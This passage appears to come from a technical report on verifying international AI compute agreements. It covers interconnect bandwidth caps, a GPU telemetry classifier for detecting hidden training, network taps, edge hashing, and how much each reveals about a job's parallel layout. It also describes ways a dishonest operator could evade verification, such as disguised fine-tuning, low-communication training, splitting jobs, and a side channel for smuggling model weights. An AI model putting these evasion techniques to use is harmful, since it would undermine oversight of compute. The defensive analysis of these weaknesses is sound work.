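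The training workloads were fine-tuning runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a small mixture-of-experts model. Both runs used sharding in which accelerators repeatedly gather parameters as well as combine gradients. The inference workloads were an image generator, a video generator, and Llama 2 70B responding to text requests.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
| --- | --- |
| Training | About 1 GB/s in one comparison, 2–3 GB/s in others |
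| Text generation | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Less than image generation |

Video generation produced less traffic because the accelerators took so long to make each clip. All three kinds of inference stayed under 1 MB/s once the model had loaded.

Based on these results, the experimenters proposed 1 MB/s of traffic between the servers as an alarm threshold and possibly as a hard limit. One of their baseline training runs sent more than 10 TB between the servers, which takes less than an hour and a half at 2 GB/s but would take nearly four months at 1 MB/s.

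The measured ratio of 100,000 is close to the ratio estimated for DeepSeek-R1, but this is partly a coincidence. In one of the comparisons, the text model received only one request every two seconds, far fewer than a commercial service would get. The training setup was also unrepresentative, because a real training cluster has much faster links and would produce more traffic. The test is therefore better evidence of which workload produces more traffic than of how much more it produces.

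Image generation produced about 700 KB/s of traffic, close to the 1 MB/s limit. The image model received one request every two seconds, so each image accounted for about 1.4 MB. A server that produced images twice as fast would exceed the limit. Scher and Thiergart anticipated this problem and suggested restricting many pods to text, with extra oversight for those that handle images or video.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set a second alarm for any server that transferred more than 2 GB in an hour. This running total includes every byte, so it counts bursts that the first alarm can miss between readings. But 2 GB per hour averages 0.56 MB/s, so a server that generated images continuously at 700 KB/s would set off the second alarm but not the first.

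The experimenters chose these thresholds largely by looking at graphs of their own experiments. A verifier would need a better method, tested on the workloads the prover actually runs.

### The burst when a model loads

A server has to receive the model's parameters before it can answer requests, and this transfer exceeded the limit in the test. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB and would take about 39 hours to transfer at 1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart calculated that Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load at their stricter limit.

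Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. The exception would have to be narrow, because loading a model moves about as many bytes as one exchange of its gradients. The direction of traffic helps to distinguish the two, since parameters flow only into the group during loading, while training sends data both ways. They also propose a server trusted by the verifier, which would check a set of parameters before passing it into the group.

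### Low-communication training

Low-communication training is the most direct challenge to a limit on bytes sent between servers. Copies of a model combine their results less often than in ordinary data parallelism. Researchers developed these methods to train across distant data centres, where fast links are expensive or unavailable.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one published method, DiLoCo, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It cut total traffic between the servers from more than 10 TB to roughly 100 GB. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between. The bursts were thousands of times larger than the text-generation traffic, and the researchers concluded that an alarm set at 1 MB/s would easily catch them.

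That conclusion applies to one basic implementation, in which nobody tried to disguise the bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that further advances could allow training below the limit, and that they don't know whether a dangerous training run is possible with much less traffic than they measured.

A hard limit also slows low-communication training less than ordinary training. At 1 MB/s, sending the remaining 100 GB would take 28 hours, compared with months for the original 10 TB. The limit slows larger models more because each exchange contains more data. Without compression, sending one full set of two-byte gradients would take about four and a half hours for the 8-billion-parameter model but more than 15 days for a 671-billion-parameter model. This helps the verifier, since the rule concerns large models.

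Scher and Thiergart assumed a low-communication version of Llama training that uses 13.1 MB/s. It would run about 100 times slower under their limit of 125 KB/s, but only 13 times slower under a limit of 1 MB/s. They describe their allowance for low-communication methods as rough and a large source of error, and they expect that any limit would have to change as the methods improve.

### Training that resembles inference

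A limit based on gradient traffic works best against pre-training, the long first stage in which developers train all of a model's parameters on large amounts of text. Other stages can look more like inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, much of the computing is inference because the model generates many answers and then learns from their scores. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left open whether their limits would prevent reinforcement learning. They also didn't test methods that update only a small fraction of the parameters and so exchange fewer gradients.

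Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that developers might one day spend most of their computing on generating text for models to learn from. An interconnect limit would not slow that part of the work, so a verifier could confirm that groups were exchanging few bytes while the developer still made a model more capable.

The limit could also flag permitted work. Developers use many accelerators for short experiments, whose traffic might resemble that of a large training run. Scientific programs such as weather simulations can run on the same chips, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not measure any.

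### Trusting the counters

The prototype ran software on the prover's own servers, so a dishonest prover could easily change the readings. It also monitored only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, not other network cards or the management network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a prover would have to show that the monitoring covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the reports. They suggest a stronger version in which security hardware signs the readings, but their experiment did not include it.

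They think the simple version could still help build confidence if used voluntarily within one country. They estimate that engineers could deploy it in a few person-weeks without buying new hardware. An agreement between rival governments would need equipment that enforces the limit outside the prover's control. A separate 2026 prototype by Amodo moves the restriction closer to the hardware, using programmable network processors to limit the bandwidth of each tray in a rack.

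Even a secure limiter covers only the connections that pass through it. Scher and Thiergart suggest metal enclosures to block hidden radio links, along with checks on the supply of cables and other network equipment.

### What the verifier learns

In the simplest version, the verifier learns each link's maximum rate and the number of accelerators in each group. If a trusted device enforces the maximum rates, the verifier doesn't need to know how much traffic each link carries. The group size limits how many accelerators a model inside the group can be divided across, but it doesn't show how the prover has divided the model.

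Continuous monitoring reveals more, because a record of traffic over time would show roughly how busy a service is and when its customers use it. At two bytes per token, 10 KB/s of uncompressed text would be about 5,000 tokens per second. Encryption would hide the text but not the volume. These usage patterns could be commercially sensitive, even though they reveal little about how the model works.

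The size of the loading burst can indicate how many parameters the model has. A transfer of 140 GB suggests 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 billion at one byte each. The verifier would also learn how often the prover replaces a model. Padding the transfer to a standard size could hide the parameter count, provided the exception allowed enough time for the larger transfer.

Provers also reveal information when they negotiate exceptions. In the protocol that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, the verifier suggests a default limit between 1 and 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s), and a prover with unusual needs can ask for more. To justify the request, the prover might have to explain that it generates images or that its models need an unusually large group.

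The rule requires only a count of bytes between servers, but the prototype also recorded packets and the traffic inside each server. The calculations for NVLink suggested that this internal traffic could help an observer work out how the accelerators in a server divide their work. A verifier who wanted only to enforce the limit could leave out the extra readings.

### A classifier that reads the chips

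Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from measurements of the accelerators themselves. They recorded nine readings from Nvidia's management library every second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe.

The researchers collected about 1,400 recordings of training, inference and other programs on nine models of GPU. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise training from 30 seconds of readings. It was correct 98.2% of the time on recordings it had not been trained on.

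The nine readings do not include NVLink traffic, but the paper credits some of the classifier's success to recognising all-gathers and reduce-scatters on NVLink. The classifier could only have detected these operations through their side effects, such as changes in power use.

No single reading would have been enough to identify training. In a separate check, Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 non-training configurations by how much arithmetic they did for each byte read from memory, and about 35% fell within the range for training. The classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time, and calculates 166 statistics from each recording. An interconnect limit requires only a byte count, but that count cannot reveal training inside a group, which the classifier can detect even on one accelerator.

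The false-alarm rate was 3.06%, so in a data centre with 10,000 accelerators doing inference, about 300 would be wrongly flagged as training at any moment if errors were spread evenly. A verifier trying to detect large-scale training could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of accelerators that appeared to be training for weeks. Averaging over time would help less if a particular kind of inference consistently looked like training.

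Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training, improving the classifier after each round of attempts. When they tested it on new kinds of disguise, it detected at least 99.6% of the training that used several GPUs. Its worst result was 42.6%, for a form of light fine-tuning designed by someone who knew how the classifier worked. All these tests used a single server with at most eight GPUs, so they do not show how well the classifier would recognise a job spread over many servers.

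The readings exclude the model's parameters and data, which is why Rahman and Tajdari call the method privacy-preserving. But the readings still reveal much more than a cap on one link would. Memory use is a clue to the model's size, and throughput can help reveal parallel groups, as it did for SkeletonHunter. Secure software on the prover's premises could run the classifier and report only whether an accelerator was training, which would keep the readings private.

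Both methods depend on readings that the prover can't forge. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the accelerator's own counters in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI programs with 97% accuracy, including on language models that were not in its training data. The test used only one accelerator. A verifier would also need physical access to install the probe and probably staff on site to guard it.

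## Checking workloads with network taps

A byte counter records how much data crosses a link, whereas a network tap can also record the data itself. A verifier can use that data to check whether traffic came from work that the prover declared. A cap on bytes between servers can't show this, because undeclared work that stays under the cap produces much the same readings as permitted work. However, a tap that can read gradients and model parameters could also leak them, so designers look for ways to let the verifier test the data without seeing it.

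According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo (2026) have built prototypes of physical taps. The complete systems described below are still designs.

### Recording samples and re-running them

Baker and colleagues outline a protocol that works roughly as follows:

1. Both sides vet the taps and install them on the connections of every accelerator or, more coarsely, every server.
2. The taps record random samples of the data going in and out. The samples include kernels, the small programs that accelerators run.
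3. The prover declares the code, data and models it used.
4. On chips that both sides have secured, the verifier re-runs some of the kernels to check that they do what they appear to do, then compares the samples with the declaration.

No one yet has a working method for the comparison in step 4. Developers write training programs in high-level languages, and other software translates these programs into kernels. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could either predict from the declared program which kernels and data the taps should have recorded, or try to reconstruct the program from the recorded kernels.

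A dishonest prover could also submit a program designed to pass a re-run. For example, its "training" code could overwrite the model's parameters with values prepared in advance and hidden in the data. Re-running the code would reproduce the declared result, even though no training took place. Tap samples make this harder because the re-run also has to reproduce the intermediate values in the samples, and the prover can't predict which values the taps will record.

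Analysing the samples could reveal much of the configuration, so the protocol depends on keeping the machine that analyses them secure. One option is a small "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies and operates its chips, while the prover monitors and restricts everything that leaves the cluster.

### Where taps are practical

Data rates vary greatly with the tap's position. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, estimates rates and costs for whole data centres. Its example is a unit of 256 Nvidia Hopper GPUs in 32 servers.

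| Place | Data rate per unit | Proposed record | Cost of parts, as a share of the data centre's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connection to the outside | 96 MB/s | Hashes of all traffic | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Up to about 380 GB/s | Hashes of all traffic | 0.3–0.75% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Up to 25.6 TB/s leaving or entering the unit | Random samples | 0.2–1.5%, depending on the links tapped |
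| Copper NVLink | Terabytes per second for each accelerator | None practical yet | No estimate |

The rate for the outside connection assumes that the unit only generates text, at 385,000 tokens per second. Most of the bytes are formatting, because many services send each token in its own wrapper of about 250 bytes. Even so, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 75 GB/s to the outside, less than the roughly 100 GB/s that Baker and colleagues give for a single tap between servers.

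Cankaya did not have data on what other traffic crosses a real data centre's outside connection, so the cost estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic. At that volume, the parts would cost $885,000, for a data centre that cost about $9.3 billion. None of the cost estimates include the physical security needed to stop the prover from routing traffic around the taps.

Recording all the traffic inside the cluster is not feasible. Cankaya proposes putting an optical splitter on every fibre between units, which would divert 5% to 10% of the light. A switch would connect one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to the recording hardware. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would mean processing about 2.5 GB/s per unit. The prover would not know which fibre was being recorded, so any transfer could end up in the sample.

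Splitters don't delay traffic, but they weaken the signal. Cankaya concludes from Meta's data on its optical links that diverting even 10% of the light would measurably increase failures across a large data centre.

Splitters can't tap copper cables, so either a tap would have to read and re-send the signal, or the maker of the switching chips would have to add a monitoring output. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Until then, optical taps would miss any job that fits inside one copper-connected rack. In Google's TPU clusters, taps placed between groups of fast-linked TPUs could likewise miss an entire frontier training run, because one group can exceed 9,000 accelerators.

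### Encrypted traffic

A tap cannot read the content of encrypted traffic, but Cankaya reports that most frontier AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks, and that Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's accelerators do not encrypt the links between chips. Where the operator does encrypt traffic, it usually holds the keys, so it can store them and supply them later when the verifier asks to check a recording.

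The exception is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that hides its keys even from the machine's owner. If the chip discards the keys after a session, nobody can decrypt the recording. Nvidia is moving towards protecting its processors, accelerators and NVLink in this way, so the problem may grow. The two sides could agree to leave the tapped links unencrypted. A tap could instead decrypt and re-encrypt passing traffic, but this would be more complex and would probably slow the network.

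### Hashing everything at the edge

The cluster fingerprinting design by Cankaya and colleagues avoids the high data rates inside the cluster by placing a device on the cluster's connection to the outside. The design relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from blocks of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. Once the verifier has the hash, the prover is committed to a particular record and can't substitute different data without being caught.

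The device sits just inside the point where the data centre removes internet encryption. It hashes packet contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends, so the prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the device has added nothing. Both sides record when each hash arrives.

The device also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic. It overwrites the unused or arbitrary parts of packet headers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Where a header needs a random number, both sides contribute to it, so neither can hide a message in it. The design doesn't require both sides to trust any single chip.

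The verifier can later challenge any hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and the model produced two answers, of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The prover sends both prompts and both answers to a secure facility, which re-runs the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches the original, the declared work accounts for that traffic.

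The verifier needs to check only a small sample. If the prover has misreported a fraction p of its records, k random challenges will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of records, regardless of the data centre's size.

The prover has to store the original data for as long as the agreement allows challenges. For 100,000 GPUs generating text, that could be 1,260 petabytes a year. Even on this deliberately pessimistic estimate, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

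The device records no traffic between accelerators, so it can't directly detect a hidden training job. But if the prover used a secretly trained model to answer outside requests, re-running those requests on the declared model should produce different answers.

### What each design discloses

The table compares what the verifier could learn about a job's configuration.

| Situation | Sampling taps inside the cluster | Hashing device at the edge |
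| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation | A sample of flow records, if the verifier can read the packet headers | Nothing about the parallel groups |
| Challenge | The layout, if the verifier can see the information used in the re-run | The same |
| Compromised device | Communicating pairs, gradients and parameters | Group sizes, if they appear in the commands that start a job |

The protocol in Cankaya's research note records packet headers and hashes of the content. Headers contain the sender and receiver addresses, so the log amounts to a sample of flow records. Over a long training run, random sampling would eventually capture most pairs of accelerators that communicate over the tapped links. The verifier could then try to recover the parallel groups as LLMPrism does, even though the content is hashed. To prevent this, the prover would need the log to omit or hash the addresses.

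The samples also need labels, because finding one unlabelled block of numbers among all the intermediate results of a training run would be very slow. Cankaya suggests labelling each transfer with its job, type of data, layer and training step. These labels would make the configuration easy to read. For instance, a link whose transfers are labelled as gradients is probably carrying data-parallel traffic, and a complete set of layer labels would show how many layers the model has. The labels therefore need as much protection as the samples.

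A compromised tap inside the cluster could expose the model itself. Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3 405B in units of 256 accelerators, each holding two complete copies of the model. By the earlier formulas, each unit would send 810 GB of parameters to other units per step, and a 0.01% sample would include 81 MB. In about 16 minutes, taps on all 64 units would collect as many bytes as the whole model contains, although many of the samples would overlap.

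The compromised taps would still have to get those samples out of the building. If they normally send only hashes, the prover can compare every hash with one it calculates itself. Cankaya also recommends sending the hashes in a fixed order and at fixed intervals, so that a tap can't hide a message in their order or timing.

The number of hashes at the edge shows roughly how busy the data centre is. But a training job within one site produces much the same edge traffic however the developer groups the accelerators.

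A compromised edge device would reveal more. According to Cankaya, it handles unencrypted traffic, including training scripts and the commands administrators send to start jobs. Those scripts often state the size of each parallel group, so whoever controlled the device could read the configuration from a few lines of text without observing traffic between accelerators.

Hashes can also reveal content that is easy to guess. If a hash covers a single token, the verifier can hash every token in the model's vocabulary, about 200,000 possibilities, and look for a match. The same attack could work on a short, standard configuration file. Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing more data at once, such as 100 packets, which leaves too many combinations to try.

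### Why a re-run needs the configuration

Re-running declared work can disclose the configuration even when the tap recorded none of the traffic between accelerators. This is because accelerators round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, when rounding to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

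The parallel layout determines the order in which numbers are added. With tensor parallelism, each accelerator adds up its own part of a sum before the group combines the parts. A group of four therefore rounds at different points from a group of eight. The results differ only slightly, but even one different bit produces a completely different hash.

In a 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya lists what the prover has to supply for an exact re-run of inference:

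- the type of accelerator;
- the model's exact parameters;
- the parallel layout, given separately for reading the prompt and writing the answer;
- the versions of the software and any custom kernels;
- the batch size for each pass through the model.

The list includes much of what an observer would try to infer from traffic, and it is harder to falsify than the traffic itself. A customer can mislead LLMPrism by padding messages, but a re-run with the wrong group size would usually produce slightly different numbers. Cankaya says rounding errors can be used to check the batch size and parallel layout precisely.

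The verifier could accept near matches instead, which might let the prover keep its layout private. But the prover could use any tolerance to hide data in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this hidden channel could carry about 0.1 bits per token, even when the facility re-runs the answers. In a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, it could carry 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring an exact match would close the channel, so the verifier has a strong reason to ask for the configuration.

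Training is harder to check than inference. Cankaya's working paper suggests dividing inference clusters into units of a few hundred accelerators and tapping only the connections that carry requests, answers and files. A training job exchanges gradients among many such units, so the tapped boundary would have to enclose the whole job, or the taps would also have to record the accelerator and storage networks.

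An exact re-run of training would probably also reveal the data-parallel layout, because a ring all-reduce adds gradients in an order that depends on which accelerators are in the ring. It would also take a lot of computing. At the speed per GPU that Meta achieved, 128 H100s would need about 13 minutes to repeat one 6.2-second step of the Llama run.

### Re-running inside the prover's data centre

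Cankaya prefers that the prover disclose the configuration only to an auditing facility inside the prover's own data centre. The facility would contain at least three small clusters, connected to outside networks only by a few controlled links. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each trust one cluster, and the clusters would use different hardware and software to make a shared flaw unlikely.

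Challenges would enter through a one-way link. Each cluster would receive the same prompts, parameters and layout, then re-run the work and check the result independently. The facility would release the outcome only if the clusters' outcomes matched, and it would send both sides the same message. In an ordinary case, the message could contain only the hashes that passed. The verifier would learn that the declared layout reproduced the result without learning the layout itself.

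A verifier who chooses the questions can learn a configuration from even very short answers. For the job with 64 accelerators in eight servers, SkeletonHunter's conditions left only 16 possible configurations, so four yes-or-no answers about group sizes would be enough to identify the right one. The two sides therefore have to agree on which tests the facility may run as well as the format of its answers.

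The verifier's cluster could also leak information by deliberately failing. If it returned a wrong result, the facility would release nothing, and the missing message would give the verifier one bit of information. Cankaya proposes that the parties investigate if such failures exceed a set limit. The facility would need stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, because the verifier's hardware would handle the prover's model and customer data. But the facility could be as small as three racks, which would make it easier to guard.

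*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement for companies that offer fine-tuning and inference. The provider stores hashes of intermediate results, and a trusted execution environment later re-runs small blocks of the computation. This design requires less equipment but depends on the security of a commercial chip. Rival governments may not accept this dependence, so Cankaya's facility uses several independently sourced machines.

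Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for such a facility. They let a prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. But Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Standard versions hide the parameters but require the prover to publish the model's architecture, including the number of layers. Researchers have hidden the architecture of simpler image models, revealing only their approximate size. Reproducing an accelerator's exact rounding inside such a proof is still an open problem.

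## Which traffic statistics answer a verifier's question without exposing the configuration

An exact re-run needs the configuration because it has to reproduce every number. For many rules, though, a verifier may only need to know whether a job is training, how large it is, or whether it runs across several sites. The verifier can answer these questions from traffic, but most measurements also reveal something about how the developer divided the work.

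### Counting the configurations that remain

One way to define exposure is to count the configurations that still fit what the verifier has seen. The fewer there are, the more the measurement has exposed. If there were K possibilities beforehand and k remain, the measurement has revealed

log₂(K / k) bits,

where one bit is a yes-or-no answer that halves the possibilities.

A job on 1,024 accelerators can be split among tensor, pipeline and data parallelism in 38 ways if all three sizes are powers of two and tensor parallelism is at most 8. Without tensor parallelism, the pipeline and data sizes must multiply to 1,024, which allows 11 combinations. Tensor groups of two, four and eight allow ten, nine and eight combinations, respectively. Identifying one of the 38 splits takes about 5.2 bits of information.

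Now suppose the verifier learns that data parallelism is 64. The tensor and pipeline sizes must then multiply to 16, so only four splits remain: 1 × 16, 2 × 8, 4 × 4 and 8 × 2. The verifier has learned 3.2 of the 5.2 bits.

This count overstates how much a developer can hide because it treats every split as equally likely. For example, one of the 38 splits is a pipeline of 1,024 stages, but Llama 3 405B has only 126 layers to divide.

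The count also leaves out some real layouts. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster run by the Japanese company SAKURA internet. One benchmark run on the cluster used 768 GPUs with tensor parallelism 8, pipeline parallelism 16 and data parallelism 6. If the pipeline and data sizes can be any whole numbers, 768 accelerators allow 60 splits. Including context parallelism, in powers of two, raises the count for 1,024 accelerators from 38 to 202.

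More seriously, the count covers only the layout. In all four splits with data parallelism 64, a copy of the model occupies 16 accelerators. If gradient traffic shows that each accelerator holds 2.4 billion parameters, the verifier can calculate that the model has about 39 billion without knowing the exact split.

### Seven measurements compared

A verifier may not know the size of the job. Suppose a site with 16,384 accelerators runs one job, which could use any power of two from 8 accelerators upwards. There are 12 possible sizes and, under the same assumptions as before, 384 possible splits.

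The job in the table uses 1,024 accelerators, with tensor parallelism 8, pipeline parallelism 2 and data parallelism 64. It trains the same 39-billion-parameter model as the 64-accelerator example, but runs 64 copies of it instead of four. The last column assumes that the verifier interprets each measurement correctly.

| Measurement | Is it training? | How large is the job? | Is it split between sites? | Configuration details exposed | Splits left |
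| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installed link capacity | Shows only whether large-scale training is possible | Upper limit | Shows only whether it could be | Largest group with fast links | 384 |
| Yes-or-no threshold alarm | Yes, for ordinary pre-training | Shows only whether it extends beyond one group | Yes, if the alarm is on the link between sites | Very little, if alarms are infrequent | 294 |
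| Total bytes over a long window | Yes, for ordinary pre-training | Weak clue | Yes, if the counter is on the link between sites | Number of parameters multiplied by number of steps | About 294 |
| Throughput per card | Usually | Yes, by counting cards with the same rhythm | Probably, if cards at both sites share a rhythm | Step length, number of copies, perhaps pipeline stages | 4 or 1 |
| Traffic matrix | Probably | Yes | Yes | Parallel groups, accelerators with the busiest experts | 2 or 1 |
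| Flow records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Parallel groups, micro-batches, parameters per accelerator | 1 |
| Routing traces or content | Content shows this, traces may not | Content shows this, traces do not | Content shows this, traces do not | Model dimensions, the text and possibly the parameters | 384 for traces, 1 for content |

Installed link capacity has already served as a legal criterion. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a 2023 US executive order required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. About 100,000 H100s running at peak 16-bit speed would reach the first threshold. The US government revoked the order in January 2025. Such a criterion describes installed hardware, so it exposes nothing about a particular job, but it also can't distinguish a cluster running a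 training job from an idle one.

Heavy traffic between groups of 128 accelerators triggers the alarm in the table. Any training job on 256 or more accelerators would set it off, so the alarm leaves the verifier with 294 possible splits and reveals only 0.4 bits. This assumes one alarm for the whole site. If each group had its own alarm, the verifier would see that eight groups were involved, infer that the job uses 1,024 accelerators, and be left with 38 possible splits.

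How often an alarm reports also affects how much it reveals. An alarm that reports every 15 seconds, the interval at which Sarbakysh and Moskvin sampled their counters, gives 5,760 yes-or-no answers a day. Those answers could show the rhythm of a job with long steps, which a single daily answer could not.

The total bytes crossing a link between two sites can reveal a model's size, but only if the verifier knows how long each training step takes. Suppose Meta had divided the 128 copies of Llama 3 405B between two sites, and each ring of accelerators crossed the link once in each direction. The link would carry about 2.4 terabytes each way per step, or six bytes per parameter, regardless of the number of copies. A day's total would be about 34 petabytes, but a model twice as large that took twice as long per step would produce the same total.

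Where the counter sits therefore affects privacy as much as what it counts. Cankaya points out that a tap can miss traffic that stays at lower levels of the network. This makes a hidden job harder to find, but it helps protect the configuration when the verifier only needs to know whether a job spans two sites, because a counter between the sites reveals almost nothing about the layout inside either one.

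The traffic matrix could fit two different splits of the accelerators into pipeline stages and model copies, because it has no timing. In an interleaved pipeline, the last stage sends activations back to the first, so the stages form a ring, as copies can when they exchange gradients. Two copies of a 64-stage pipeline could therefore connect the same accelerators as 64 copies of a two-stage pipeline. A verifier can tell them apart with flow records, which add the size and time of each transfer.

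Routing traces are near the bottom of the table because they can expose the text. They do not rule out any splits, because they list experts rather than accelerators. Comparing measurements only by how many splits they rule out would therefore make a routing trace look as harmless as a record of the cabling.

Some rules can't be checked without examining the content of the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that their method can't distinguish inference on one model from inference on another, so byte counts would not be enough to check a rule that a site may run only approved models.

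### When the rule limits what the developer wants to hide

A rule might limit the number of accelerators, but developers may want to keep that number private. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers limits on the size of a training cluster as a way to restrict high-risk training. Jiang and colleagues list the number of machines among the details that cloud customers conceal. A verifier can't confirm that a job is below a size limit without learning something about its size.

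A verifier learns less if a trusted third party counts the accelerators and reports only whether there are at least 1,024. In the example, a verifier who counts them directly learns that there are exactly 1,024, which reveals 3.3 bits before any attempt to recover the groups. The third party would answer yes, which leaves 230 splits and reveals 0.7 bits. A no would leave 154 splits and reveal 1.3 bits.

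Rules based on total computation also depend on job size. The EU AI Act, as Ansari describes it, places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At the speed Meta achieved, 1,024 H100s would take about 283 days to reach that total, while 16,384 would take less than 18 days. To calculate the total, the verifier needs the number of accelerators, their speed and the length of the run. It doesn't need to know how the work was split among the accelerators, so the developer has a good case for withholding that.

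A size threshold can also protect most jobs from examination. Konishi and colleagues recorded the jobs of a medical language-model project on their cluster. Jobs on 17 or more servers (at least 136 GPUs) made up only 3.3% of the total but used 73.3% of the GPU time, so a rule limited to jobs of that size would have covered most of the computing and left almost 97% of jobs unexamined. An agreement on frontier models would set a much higher threshold, but the researchers note that larger clusters show the same pattern.

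A developer could try to evade a threshold by splitting a run into small jobs that appear separate. The verifier would then have to measure traffic between the small jobs to check whether they exchanged gradients. Those measurements would also cover small jobs that really are separate, which the threshold was meant to exempt.

### Averaging over longer periods

Averaging traffic over longer periods hides its timing but preserves its volume. For example, Konishi and colleagues calculated SAKURAONE's throughput from byte counters on its network cards, read about 60 seconds apart. The table gives their figures for two jobs, each at its peak network traffic, with sent and received data added together.

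| | Job A | Job B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers | 64 | 32 |
| Throughput per network port | About 22.6 GB/s on all eight | About 18.9 GB/s on six, 8.0 GB/s on two |
| Average NVLink throughput per GPU | 502 GB/s | 114.5 GB/s |

The researchers warn that their 60-second readings smooth out bursts shorter than a second, so the true peaks may have been higher. This smoothing also removes most of what SkeletonHunter relies on. One reading would cover almost ten steps of the Llama run, or two 30-second steps, so a verifier couldn't recover the step length or the delays between pipeline stages.

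Training is still easy to distinguish from inference after the traffic is averaged. The paper doesn't specify what the two jobs were doing, but most jobs of their size continued training existing models with 70 billion or more parameters. A port in job A averaged more than 20,000 times the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for traffic between servers.

Some information about the layout also remains. Job B's two slow ports are obvious even in the 60-second data, and readings from the connections between its GPUs and the rest of the server showed the same imbalance. Konishi and colleagues do not identify the cause. Such an imbalance could come from the way a job uses its network cards, so a developer who wanted to hide the layout would also have to hide differences between cards.

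Averaging also doesn't hide the ratio between different kinds of traffic. In the Llama calculation, each accelerator sends about nine times as much data over NVLink as over its network card. That ratio is the same over a minute, an hour or a day, and it gives a clue to the size of the tensor group.

Adding up the traffic of many cards hides more. SAKURAONE's switches reported totals for half of the cluster at a time, and Konishi and colleagues could not attribute these totals to individual jobs. Around job B's peak, traffic between the switches and the servers varied between 254.5 and 626.9 GB/s within a few seconds, partly because another job was running on six servers. A verifier could still tell from such totals that a lot of data was moving, but not how large any one job was, which a developer might welcome.

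For a rule about training runs that last months, a verifier could measure traffic over a day or a week, but the alarm threshold would have to fall as the window grew. The low-communication training run that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested sent about 100 GB between servers. Averaged over a day, that is 1.2 MB/s, just above their proposed limit. Over a week it is 0.17 MB/s, well below the limit and easy to mistake for inference. A single short run doesn't matter to a rule about large-scale training, but a developer could also keep the average low by alternating short periods of communication with long periods of local training. A cap on total bytes per week would deal with this better than a cap on the average rate designed for five-minute windows.

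### Reporting only the verdict

A device that both sides trust could collect detailed records and report only a yes or no on whether the job complies. It could run something like LLMPrism internally and count the accelerators in each job. Unlike averaging, this doesn't make the measurement less accurate, because the device works with the full data.

Ansari reviews several ways to build such a device. One proposal puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors every instruction and every transfer to and from the chip. Its designers have to secure only one component, but if an attacker breaks it, the whole scheme fails. It is also unclear how much the processor would slow the chip.

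A cheaper approach would use the counters that H100s already have, including those for NVLink traffic. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest owner. He suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and sealed processors where the stakes are higher. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years to deploy it widely.

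The prover also needs assurance that the device reveals nothing else. The prover could restrict what leaves the device, as it would for a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues add that a prover who knows which test the device is running may be able to work out the expected answer and compare it with what the device sends. A device that should send only one yes or no per day can hide very little stolen information in its output.

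The verifier's main worry is tampering. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security hardware that Intel and AMD use to protect data and boot chips securely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that manufacturers did not design today's trusted execution environments to withstand an untrusted owner with unsupervised physical access.

Measuring job size is also difficult, because no single chip exchanges data with the whole job. In the example, each accelerator communicates with only a handful of the other 1,023. To count all 1,024, devices on different chips would have to combine their lists of partners. The combined list would amount to a traffic matrix, which reveals the parallel groups, so the device that assembled it would need especially strong protection.

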